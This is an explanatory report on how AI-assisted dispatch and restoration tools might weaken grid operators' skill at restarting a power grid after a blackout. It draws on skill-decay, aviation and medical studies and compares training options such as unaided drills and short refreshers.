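Tu and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to dispatch model grids with 30 and 118 buses. At each step, the agent receives the demand across the grid and the previous output of every generator. It then sets each generator's new output and voltage. The reward during training is

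r = βr<sub>grid</sub> + αΦ

where r<sub>grid</sub> falls if the dispatch is expensive or breaks a limit on voltage, line flow, reactive power or ramping. Φ is a score from a language model, which judges the agent's behaviour against rules that engineers have written in ordinary language. The constants β and α set how much each part counts.

The language model gives a new score once every fixed number of steps, and the agent reuses the last score in between. A human expert can review questionable scores and correct them or the instructions behind them. In the tests, the language model's feedback made the agent safer than one trained with a standard version of the same learning method. Adding the expert's corrections gave the best overall performance and steadier training.

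The expert corrects the agent's training. Once training ends, the agent can choose each dispatch without waiting for the expert or the language model, which makes it fast enough for real-time work. A person would then no longer set or approve individual outputs and voltages unless the grid company added that step, so the title's phrase "human-in-the-loop" could mislead a control room manager.

The agent would need much more development before it could help with a restart. It is designed to keep costs low, it assumes that demand is known everywhere, and it can't close breakers. Its network equations describe steady conditions and leave out the dip in frequency after a load block connects. ERCOT nevertheless lists restoration after a blackout among the possible uses of reinforcement learning.

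The zone controller that engineers tried at Redhouse in Scotland comes closest to this kind of independence on real equipment, though only on an isolated network without ordinary customers.

### NERC's position on the final decision

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations says the operator should have the final input. It also has a chapter on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other. Companies don't have to follow the paper's advice. NERC has since included AI tools in its draft plan for standards work through 2029, but its current restoration standards don't mention them.

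"Final input" is easy to apply to a tool like GridOptions, because the operator can reject a recommendation. The term is much less clear for an agent that sets dozens of outputs and voltages every few minutes. A person could approve the agent's general limits and keep the ability to switch it off, but couldn't examine every setting. To use the authority to refuse well, the operator would also need enough independent knowledge to recognise a bad decision.

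### The New York inquiry

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to provide a complete inventory of their AI systems within 60 days (by 16 November). The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities must then file twice a year. They must state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

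The order opened an inquiry and didn't report findings, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The regulators' warning about dependency is therefore a reason to collect evidence, not a measurement of how dependent utilities have become.

The order, as quoted by Utility Dive, lists many possible faults, including hallucinations, bias, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Most of these are ways the software could fail. A restart also raises the question of whether staff could do the work themselves when the software fails.

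The uses reported so far are mostly outside the control room. In *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, King (2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it also uses AI to find equipment problems early and improve its maps. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone images for managing vegetation near its lines.

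The order defines an AI system broadly, as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. Read literally, this might even include the optimisation programs that have dispatched generators for decades. This definition lengthens inventories, but it could also reveal older automation that affects operators' practice more than a new chatbot does.

The inventories may still miss the most relevant control room, that of the New York Independent System Operator, which dispatches the state's generators. The order is addressed to utilities, and the system operator answers mainly to FERC. The commission also asked for each utility's AI policies and procedures, which it will compare with common governance frameworks. A utility could describe all of these accurately without showing that its operators can manage without the tools.

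### Which automated tasks a restart needs

The last two columns of this table are analysis, based on the steps of a restart. They don't come from a test of operators.

| Use | Status | What the operator does less | Does a restart need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic generation control | In use for decades | Balancing by hand | Yes, from the first load block |
| Dispatch optimisation | In use for decades | Choosing each plant's output | Yes, but without regard to cost |
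| ERCOT's battery and large-load forecasts | Deployed | Estimating ordinary demand and stored energy | Very little |
| ERCOT's price-error detector | In development in August 2025 | Nothing directly, since it serves market analysts | No |
| eGridGPT | Research project | Looking up procedures and gathering data | Somewhat |
| Genesis Mission operator support | Funded in 2026 | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool |
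| GridOptions | Deployed | Comparing ways to relieve congestion | Partly, for knowledge of the network |
| Zone controller | Piloted at Redhouse | Balancing and synchronising a small island | Yes |
| Tu and colleagues' agent | Simulated | Setting outputs and voltages | Yes |

Knowledge of the network is probably the most valuable thing an operator brings from daily work to a restart. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the laboratory formerly called NREL, lists a deep understanding of current system performance among the principles of running a grid reliably, along with respect for expertise and a reluctance to oversimplify. An operator who has spent years rerouting power around full lines knows which substations can be split, which lines run close together and which plant is slow to answer the phone.

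By this reasoning, GridOptions deserves more attention than ERCOT's forecasts, even though a person still makes the decision in both cases. GridOptions replaces part of the operator's reasoning about how the network behaves, whereas the forecasts supply a number that the operator would otherwise estimate.

Daily work on a live grid teaches only part of what a restart requires, and some of what it teaches is wrong for a restart. Bringing another line into service often relieves a congested grid, but on a small island during a restart, the unloaded line can push the voltage too high.

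The same is true of sensing how generators respond. A load block that barely moves the frequency of a large grid can cause a dangerous dip on a small electrical island. An operator could dispatch the large grid by hand for twenty years without getting a feel for the small one, so a simulator may be the only place to learn this.

Ordinary control-room work overlaps most with a restart in voltage control. Spanish operators were switching shunt reactors by hand before the Iberian blackout, and energising an unloaded line during a restart takes the same equipment and much the same judgment. The expert panel recommends automatic reactor controls, which would give operators fewer chances to see how a reactor affects voltage.

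## Whether AI assistance would wear the skill away

Engineers have worried about operators losing practice ever since computers began running industrial plants. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of this argument. It deals mainly with industrial processes, but it opens with a quotation that describes electric power networks as highly automated systems that still need people.

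Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, she argues, and leave the operator with the rest, including abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job. Operators used to prepare for these by doing the ordinary work, but the computer now does that work. When a person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

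Bainbridge describes a loss of hands-on control and a loss of knowledge. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may overshoot too, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the corrections. Knowledge fades because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't replace that experience.

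Her paper relies on reasoning and other people's studies, and control rooms have changed a great deal since 1983. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, also a reflection rather than a measurement, reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

For AI-assisted dispatch to weaken a grid restart in this way, all of the following would have to be true:

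- People will sometimes have to restart a grid when the software is missing or wrong.
- Some of the judgment they need comes from daily work.
- AI takes over that part of daily work.
- Without it, the judgment fades or never forms, by enough to matter.
- Drills don't make up for the loss.

Recent blackouts give good reason to think that software or its data could fail when operators need it. How much of the relevant work AI takes over depends on the tool. A program that compares switching plans takes over much more of it than a demand forecast does. The claims about daily work, fading skills and drills are harder to judge.

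### The objection that only drills maintain the skill

Operators hardly ever restore a grid. Even someone who has spent 20 years in the British national control room has never restarted the grid after a total shutdown. Any skill they have at it must come from courses, simulators and studying the plan, and AI-assisted dispatch takes away none of these. Flying is different, because an autopilot does the same task that the pilot must do when it disconnects. On this view, anyone worried about restoration skill should look at how often operators train rather than at the dispatch software.

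The objection rules out the simplest form of the claim that AI would erode the skill, because AI can't take away an operator's feel for connecting 10 MW blocks of load to a lone hydro unit if daily work never developed it.

Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. A reliable grid also gives operators few chances to step in, whatever software runs it. But she thought training had limits, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. She therefore wanted simulators to teach general strategies instead of set responses. Operators need to know the process well to invent a new strategy, and they may gain that knowledge outside the drill.

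### What daily work may contribute

Daily work could maintain the knowledge needed for a restart, even if it never includes one. For example, an operator who has to replace a damaged cranking path needs to know the network well. An operator who spent a full week every year in restoration drills would still spend roughly 40 times as long on ordinary shifts, so much of this knowledge probably comes from the shifts. But time on shift doesn't prove learning, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the knowledge carries over to a restart. If very little does, AI assistance with daily work would do little to erode the restart skill.

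The objection also assumes that people arrive at a drill already knowing the grid. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. Many of today's grid operators likewise learned to relieve congestion before software proposed the switching. Weinschenk (2026) studied data centres, which have similar control rooms, and argues in *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* that AI may prevent skills from developing in the first place. She describes companies that hire people from other industries, train them quickly for specific tasks with AI support and leave the difficult problems to a few experts. A one- or two-day drill can refresh an operator's knowledge of the grid, but it may be too short to teach it.

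Even if operators kept their skills, AI could make a restart harder by reducing their number. A restart without SCADA needs more people than a normal day. If AI let a company run each shift with four operators instead of six, the company would have fewer trained people to call in. There is little sign of this so far. In Svensson's *Being in Control* (2025), some of the Nordic operators who answered a questionnaire expected more operators and new roles. Her interviewees from hydropower, however, expected companies to control several plants from one centre. That could leave fewer people who know an individual plant well, and hydro plants are often the black start units.

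The most damaging reply to the objection is that if operators learn to restart a grid only in drills, using AI in those drills could take away the practice that matters most. A company that has bought restoration planning software will reasonably want its operators to practise with it, and North American rules allow it to leave the software on in every drill. Operators could then spend the drills approving a computed plan. According to Bainbridge, people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking.

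### How fast unused skills fade

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on what happens to skills that people stop using. People tested on the day of training had lost almost none of their skill. After more than a year without use, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an average trainee would then score below about 92% of people who had just finished training.

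Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, by 1.15 standard deviations compared with 0.75. This is a concern for restoration, which is mostly planning, judging and talking. But half of the results came from gaps in practice of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year, so the figure of 1.4 depends on a few results.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13.

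At the rate for accuracy, an operator who trained once a year would lose almost a full standard deviation before the next course. This is only a rough guide, because few restoration tasks besides reading a synchroscope resemble the skills in the analysis. Skills learned in training for real jobs may also last longer. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from work-related training and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. Losses after gaps of more than a day ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear link to the length of the gap.

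These studies suggest that restoration skill already fades between drills, without any AI. North American rules allow a company to go nearly three years between large regional drills, so operators may have lost a good deal of skill by the time they practise together again. Some of the weakness that people might later blame on AI probably exists now, and researchers would have to measure it before AI is introduced to know how much AI had added.

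The meta-analyses also mostly cover people who stopped using a skill. Operators with AI assistance would still watch the grid and make some decisions, which might preserve part of the skill. Airline pilots are a better comparison because they supervise automation for most of every flight.

### Pilots who could still fly but lost their place

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time, most of it in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different amounts of automation while the researchers counted their errors and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about.

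The pilots' hand-flying had held up well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flight controls off. Yet when the pilots flew the arrival that way, they went off course in just one of 48 assignments. They missed slightly more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot on, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate using radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next step of the route. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method early in their careers, but none still practised it. They could operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and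 six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When an altimeter failed, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five didn't check it against the cockpit's other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. A grid operator could make the same mistake by doubting a voltage reading without comparing it with those from nearby substations.

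Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their reasoning skills by closely following what the automation does. This is plausible, but the correlation can't show it, because less able pilots might also be more easily distracted.

Seven of the pilots in the study said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures, though a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. Casner and colleagues think the airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Restoration drills, which use pre-planned failures, could have the same weakness.

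Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on only one occasion and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. The errors fit the idea that unused reasoning skills fade, but the study can't show how good these pilots had been earlier or how much of any decline automation caused.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

A study of endoscopists in Poland compares their performance before and after AI arrived. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the live video. Doctors then did examinations with or without the software, assigned at random by date.

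Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. Zhou (2025) reviews these results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

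Zhou has several doubts about the study, which was observational. The patients before and after differed in sex and in how many had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found a fall, but others may remain. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced ones barely changed.

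Even if the fall was real, the doctors may have looked less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out, rather than because they had lost skill. Three months is a short time for specialists with an average of 28 years' experience to lose an ability, especially when they were still doing some examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", as quoted by the HMP Global Learning Network. Zhou cites another study in which doctors' eyes moved over a shorter distance when the software was on.

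A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. The doctors' detection rate kept improving even in examinations without AI, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But a February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that doctors working without the software found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those using it, and also found more of the larger growths. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths.

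Software can draw a doctor's attention away from something important while it is running. This differs from lost skill because the doctor may be as able as ever. A grid tool that highlights overloaded lines could similarly distract an operator from a slow rise in voltage. The clinical studies disagree about whether AI reduces what doctors can do alone, so they only weakly support a prediction about grid operators.

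### Skill decay, automation bias and never having learned

People often use "deskilling" for three problems that would show up differently in a control room. The table lists the expected signs of each.

| Problem | Who has it | When it shows | What a test would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Experienced operators | When the software is off | Performance falls with time since the last unaided practice and recovers with a refresher |
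| Automation bias | Anyone using the software | When the software is on and wrong | Operators accept bad advice on problems they would solve correctly alone |
| Never having learned | Operators who trained with the software | When the software is off | Newcomers do worse than earlier newcomers did, and a short refresher isn't enough |

Suppose planning software ignores cold load pickup and recommends reconnecting a district that drew 10 MW before the blackout but will now draw 20. An operator with automation bias accepts the recommendation and closes the breaker. If the software is down, an operator whose skill has decayed may choose the same district because he no longer recalls the rule about cold loads. A newcomer may choose it because he never understood why the rule exists. The frequency falls by the same amount in all three cases, but the company would need a different remedy for each.

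The three problems would also develop at different speeds. Automation bias could appear in the first week and disappear when someone switches the tool off. Skill decay would take months or years. If newcomers never learned the skill, a company might not notice for a decade or more, until the operators who trained without the software had retired.

Automation bias may be weaker among experts than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of those nine had recruited people online for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The survey suggests that many participants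 had no reason to check the advice.

Grid operators have strong reasons to check an AI tool's advice, but experts sometimes follow bad advice even in their own jobs. Weinschenk describes an Amazon engineer who caused an outage in March 2026 by making a change based on inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had taken from an outdated source. The engineer hadn't checked the advice further. A restoration tool with an old copy of the plan could mislead an operator in the same way. During a restart, the operator would also be tired and short of time, and might have no good measurements to check the advice against.

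### What studies of grid operators have found

Svensson provides the most direct evidence on whether operators fear losing their skills. She interviewed 18 people with experience of Nordic control rooms for transmission grids, hydropower and nuclear power, half of whom had worked as operators. She also surveyed 15 transmission operators by questionnaire.

Several interviewees feared that automation would turn operators into passive observers who lose their skills and struggle when something goes wrong. One from a transmission company said much of the training now happens "during work", because operators still make the decisions. This person thought the company would have to train people more if a computer made them. In the questionnaire, a power system analyst wondered whether staff would keep the manual procedures fresh, and asked, "or will we forget how to do it without automation?"

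These comments support the idea that operators learn things from daily work that they would otherwise have to learn in drills. But they are opinions, and Svensson didn't test anyone's skill. She found interviewees through existing contacts and couldn't tell how many operators had received the questionnaire. Nine of the 15 operators were also optimistic about more automated tools, and 12 thought such tools would make their work more efficient.

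Her results also complicate the usual picture of people gradually losing practice. Wind and solar power have made the grid less predictable, and one hydropower interviewee said the job had shifted from monitoring to action. If AI absorbs only the extra work, operators may get about as much hands-on practice as they did before. The switching engineers who replied, whose job includes reconfiguring the grid after a large disturbance, reported no change in their tasks over the past five years. Automation at these companies may therefore have changed little so far in the work closest to a restart.

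Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States has tested AI advice in a simulated control room. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype neural network that recommended how to prevent overloads and other violations if a piece of equipment failed. The participant solved the same six scenarios with and without the tool, in trials of about ten minutes. The researchers recorded times and actions, estimated mental effort from changes in heart rhythm, and asked about trust after each trial.

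The tool made no significant difference to performance, partly because the participant tended to ignore it. He preferred the operations manual and his own knowledge, and in five of the six scenarios he trusted the tool less than the procedures. The tool identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, and some of its advice didn't match normal practice. His mental effort rose slightly earlier in the trials with the tool, perhaps because he was checking advice he distrusted.

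That is the opposite of automation bias. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), distinguishes relying on automation too much from rejecting advice that would have helped, and a grid company has to worry about both. But the experiment had only one participant, a research engineer with control room experience, and the tool was at an early stage. Operators might trust a better tool more, even when it is wrong. The experiment also lasted only three part-day sessions, which is too short to show a skill fading over years.

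PNNL has since worked on measuring how operators think. The April 2026 slides *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describe simulator training with operators from four utilities. A trainer stopped periodically to ask what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, then rated the answers from 1 to 5. Operators also talked about plans and backup options that the ratings didn't capture, such as whether a line from a neighbouring company would speed up a restoration.

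The laboratory is now preparing a 12-hour course in critical thinking and a way to score which displays an operator opens after an event. The score compares the operator's steps with an ideal list:

content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of steps on both lists, FP the number of unnecessary steps and FN the number of missing ones. If the ideal list has six displays and an operator opens four of them and one unnecessary display, the score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. A second score measures whether the shared steps came in the right order. Fallon doesn't compare operators who use AI with those who don't, but measures like these could show, long before a blackout, whether operators' reasoning was changing.

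### The case that AI would help

AI might instead make operators better at a restart. Control rooms already overload operators with information. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed operators at TenneT, the Dutch grid company, who had to gather information from many separate tools. According to slides from AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project, conventional software can also be too slow for some real-time decisions. If AI collected the data and compared the options, operators would have more time to think about how the grid was behaving.

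Operators might not spend the time an AI tool saves them thinking about the grid. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The benefit of the saved time probably depends on whether the tool leaves the operator with something to work out.

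GridOptions, the tool TenneT uses to manage congestion, seems reasonably good in this respect. It offers several plans, and the operator chooses one and carries it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing such tools step by step so that people have time to learn. Comparing several plans could teach operators about routes they would never have thought of. But an operator who always chooses the top plan would learn much less, and offering more plans can't prevent that.

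AI could also help companies pass on what experienced operators know. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, say that experts are too busy to do much mentoring. They propose an AI assistant that runs several grid simulators, so trainees can explore how the grid behaves without first learning each program. A trainee could, for example, simulate energising a line from the other end and see what happens to the voltage. That might be better practice than an ordinary shift, because operators aren't allowed to experiment on the live grid.

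Weinschenk sees the danger in the same arrangement. If newcomers take their questions to the AI, they spend less time with senior colleagues, who may know things that nobody has written down. An assistant built on manuals and standard procedures wouldn't have that knowledge.

The help with practice scenarios could be the most useful of these benefits, because drills are rare and Casner and colleagues' results suggest that rehearsing familiar failures isn't enough. An assistant that could quickly set up hundreds of different simulated blackouts would let operators face problems that no instructor had chosen. Picault and Goubet describe a proposal and didn't test whether trainees learned more. Still, the idea that AI could improve training is at least as plausible as the prediction that it will wear the skill away, and both could happen at the same company.

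### From one pilot to a team working overnight

The pilots' case is closer to a grid restart than the endoscopists' is. Operators restoring a grid must keep track of their place in a long procedure, know what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. These are the abilities that had declined most in the pilots. Grid operators also have fewer manual skills to fall back on than pilots do, because most of their physical actions are mouse clicks and telephone calls.

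A restart is more forgiving than the situation the pilots faced. They had to respond within seconds or minutes, and the copilot had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions. Grid operators have a written plan, can usually stop to study it, and work with colleagues and support engineers who are supposed to speak up. Operators also get practice during the restart itself. By the tenth load block, an operator has seen the island respond nine times and may have recovered some of the lost feel for it. The first few blocks would be the most dangerous, because the island is smallest then and the operator has had the least practice.

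Synchronising is an exception. The operator can take as long as necessary to prepare, but then has only a second or two to close the breaker.

A restart also lasts long enough to create problems that neither the simulator experiment nor the clinic study covered. The pilots' whole experiment took about five hours, with a lunch break, while Spain's operators needed about 16 hours to restore the transmission grid. Tired operators may rely more on a computer's plan. They also have to hand over to the next shift. Bainbridge reports that operators running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator taking over a grid with several unstable islands would need at least that long. If software had been choosing the steps, the outgoing operator might be unable to explain why one island was carrying so little load or what the plan was if its generator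 failed.

Working in a team protects against one person's lapse if somebody else notices it. Today an operator who has forgotten how a long cable affects voltage may sit next to a colleague who remembers. If everyone on the shift learned the job with the same software and let it handle the same decisions, they would tend to have the same gaps, and adding more people with the same training wouldn't fill them.

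## Ways to keep people able to restart a grid

Grid companies that bring AI into the control room can have operators practise restarting the grid, test whether they still can, or make a restart depend less on their skill. The table compares the main options. The costs in it are judgements, because no grid company appears to have published figures.

| Option | What it would do | Evidence | Main cost | Support |
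|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drills with decision software off | Give practice in choosing each step | Indirect, from pilots | Less practice with the software | FERC, for drills without SCADA |
| Shifts run partly by hand | Maintain knowledge of the live network | Indirect and mixed | Dearer dispatch and some added risk | Aviation regulators, for pilots |
| Short refreshers | Restore skill between large drills | Experiments, mostly on students | A few staff hours a year | NESO, for yearly zone controller training |
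| Unscripted simulator failures | Give practice in diagnosis | No comparison on grids | Building and checking scenarios | The US aviation regulator, for pilots |
| Tools that make operators think | Preserve judgment while the software runs | Almost none from control rooms | Slower decisions | Viebahn and colleagues, for two-way tools |
| Proof of unaided restoration | Reveal lost skill before a blackout | None for grids | Test time, and operators who fail | The US aviation regulator, for pilots |
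| Automated restoration | Make a restart depend less on operators | Trials on isolated networks | Repeated tests on real equipment | NESO, with trained staff as backup |

### Practice with the software off

An unaided drill needs no new equipment. The instructor switches off the restoration planning software, and the crew chooses the cranking path and the size of each load block from the written plan, the meters and its own arithmetic. Unlike in the drills without SCADA that FERC has recommended, the operators still have their data. If a similar crew restarted the same grid with the software on, the company would also learn how much the software helps.

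The drawback of training without the AI tool is that operators get less practice with it, and they will probably have the tool in most real restarts.

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In 1996 a team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identified weaknesses in how crews managed cockpit automation. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA gives detailed guidance on flying by hand. It expects every pilot to be "fully capable" of doing so and warns that airlines may weaken the skill if they insist too much on using automation.

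The FAA wants airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights, including an occasional whole departure or arrival. The captain decides when, based on the weather, traffic, time of day, crew experience and condition of the aircraft. The FAA also wants pilots to practise with different parts of the automation off, such as flying by hand while the computer controls the thrust.

A grid company could have operators do some of the software's work themselves on a quiet night with a full crew and no storm forecast. They might work out how to relieve a congested line before looking at the software's plan, or decide for themselves which reactors to use to control voltage. Relays and automatic generation control would stay on.

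Small mistakes in dispatch needn't cost much. Take the two plants described earlier, where the cheapest way to supply 600 MW was 400 MW from plant A and 200 MW from plant B. If an operator chose 380 and 220 instead, the extra cost would be

0.05 × 20² = $20 an hour

on a total of about $19,000. The cost rises with the square of the error, so a 100 MW mistake would cost $500 an hour. A switching mistake that overloaded a line could cost far more, so software should still check the operator's plan before anyone carries it out.

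The FAA advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. That advice doesn't transfer well to grid operators, who can't choose to restart a grid the way pilots can choose to fly by hand on a clear day. Operators would never practise a restart without scheduled sessions, so they need them even though nobody knows the right interval.

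The FAA's guidance isn't binding. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also recommends balancing automation with manual skill but doesn't require it. The FAA based its advice on studies of accidents and incidents, but no published study appears to have measured whether pilots fly better because of the guidance.

The closest evidence compares pilots who get different amounts of practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that more practice would close the gap. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a grid operator with 20 years' service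 is ready for a restart.

The pilots Casner and colleagues studied still flew well by hand, though they may have lost some precision in ways too small to count as errors. Their serious lapses were in reasoning. The FAA likewise reports a pattern of accidents in which manual flying errors were linked to weak cognitive skills when something abnormal happened. Grid companies should therefore switch off the software that chooses the next step during practice, because having operators only click the breakers themselves wouldn't exercise their reasoning.

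### What a half-hour refresher can do

Psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum have studied a task that somewhat resembles a grid restart. Their simulated plant separates waste water into clean water and gas. To start it, a trainee has to open valves, wait for tanks to fill and switch on heaters, in the right order and within a few minutes.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three experiments with 80 engineering students each. In the first, trainees followed a fixed order of 13 steps. In the second, the later steps depended on a temperature reading. In the third, trainees ran two sequences at once. Everyone trained for two hours in week 1 and took a final test in week 3.

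In the second week, each student received one of three half-hour refreshers or none. The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual. Another group tried to start it once, without help. A third did exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors, but didn't run the plant.

The table shows the average share of possible mistakes that each group made in the final test.

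| Task | Practice | Single attempt | Exercises | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Steps depend on a reading | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Across the three experiments, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice worked better than a single attempt. But when the steps depended on a reading, the three refreshers taken together were not significantly better than no refresher.

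Output fell even more sharply than accuracy. Without a refresher, the students produced about a quarter as much gas as before on the fixed task and less than a tenth as much on the other two. The practice groups kept 63%, 28% and 68% of their earlier output. These figures exaggerate the loss, because Frank and Kluge compared the best of four attempts in the first week with a single attempt in the third.

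The exercises were least effective on the task most like a restart, in which the right action depended on a reading. Students who had only rehearsed the steps on a computer produced almost no gas in that task. This result should worry a grid company that meets its yearly training duty with a classroom course. Frank and Kluge suggest that a single test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time than practice, but in their experiments the two took about as long.

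Managers and ministers also watch operators during a blackout. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested 76 students on the same plant after two weeks. Before the test, half of them gave a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17 in front of a cold, silent panel. Stress didn't reduce how much gas they produced, but they got worse at checking a tank level every 50 seconds. An operator under pressure might similarly keep reconnecting customers while neglecting the voltage at a distant substation. It would be sensible to have one person do nothing but monitor readings during a restart.

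In another experiment, which Kluge (2016) describes in *Cognitive Readiness*, trainees learned to start a plant, ran it in normal operation for 20 minutes in each of the next two weeks, and had to start it again in the third. She concludes that normal operation alone doesn't keep people ready. This supports the objection that a restart skill comes from drills rather than ordinary shifts. But 40 minutes of routine work by beginners can't show what operators learn from years on a real network. The trainees also repeated a fixed procedure, and improvising a new cranking path takes more knowledge than that.

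None of these experiments shows how often grid operators should drill. Frank and Kluge warn that their findings don't extend to gaps of months or years. Their students were also beginners, and experienced operators probably forget more slowly. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on a yearly drill alone. *Procedural skill retention and decay* supports this conclusion, reporting that half the gains were gone after about 11 months on measures that combined speed and accuracy.

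Short sessions between the large drills look like the cheapest improvement. In a control room with 20 operators, for example, half an hour each per month would take 120 staff hours a year, compared with 320 for one two-day drill. Half an hour is too short to rebuild a grid, but an operator could practise the most dangerous part: energising a cranking path, starting one plant and adding the first few load blocks.

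Operators could do many of these sessions alone. Arthur et al. (2025) found that a little individual practice did a lot to preserve a team's performance, but a little team practice didn't do the same for individuals' performance. Companies would still need the large drills to practise coordinating with each other.

In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) gave 24 trainee chemical technicians a refresher in virtual reality, and the trainees made fewer errors and responded to emergencies faster. In a second study, 45 people practised teamwork through a game at work and then used more of the skills it taught. Both groups were small, but the studies show that short refreshers can fit into an industrial workplace.

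A refresher might help after the blackout has begun. Frank and Kluge draw on a theory that an unused skill mostly stays in memory but becomes harder to recall. If that is right, an experienced operator could recover much of it quickly. The next shift will often have several hours before it takes over. If the training simulator has backup power, that crew could rehearse the coming steps on a simulation of the grid in its current state. The benefit of rehearsing then is an inference, but a company could test it in its next long drill.

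### Failures that nobody scripted

Operators who practise the same restart every month could learn that one scenario very well and little else. The FAA warns that pilots know many standard hand-flown exercises so well that the exercises don't reveal their underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected situations, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

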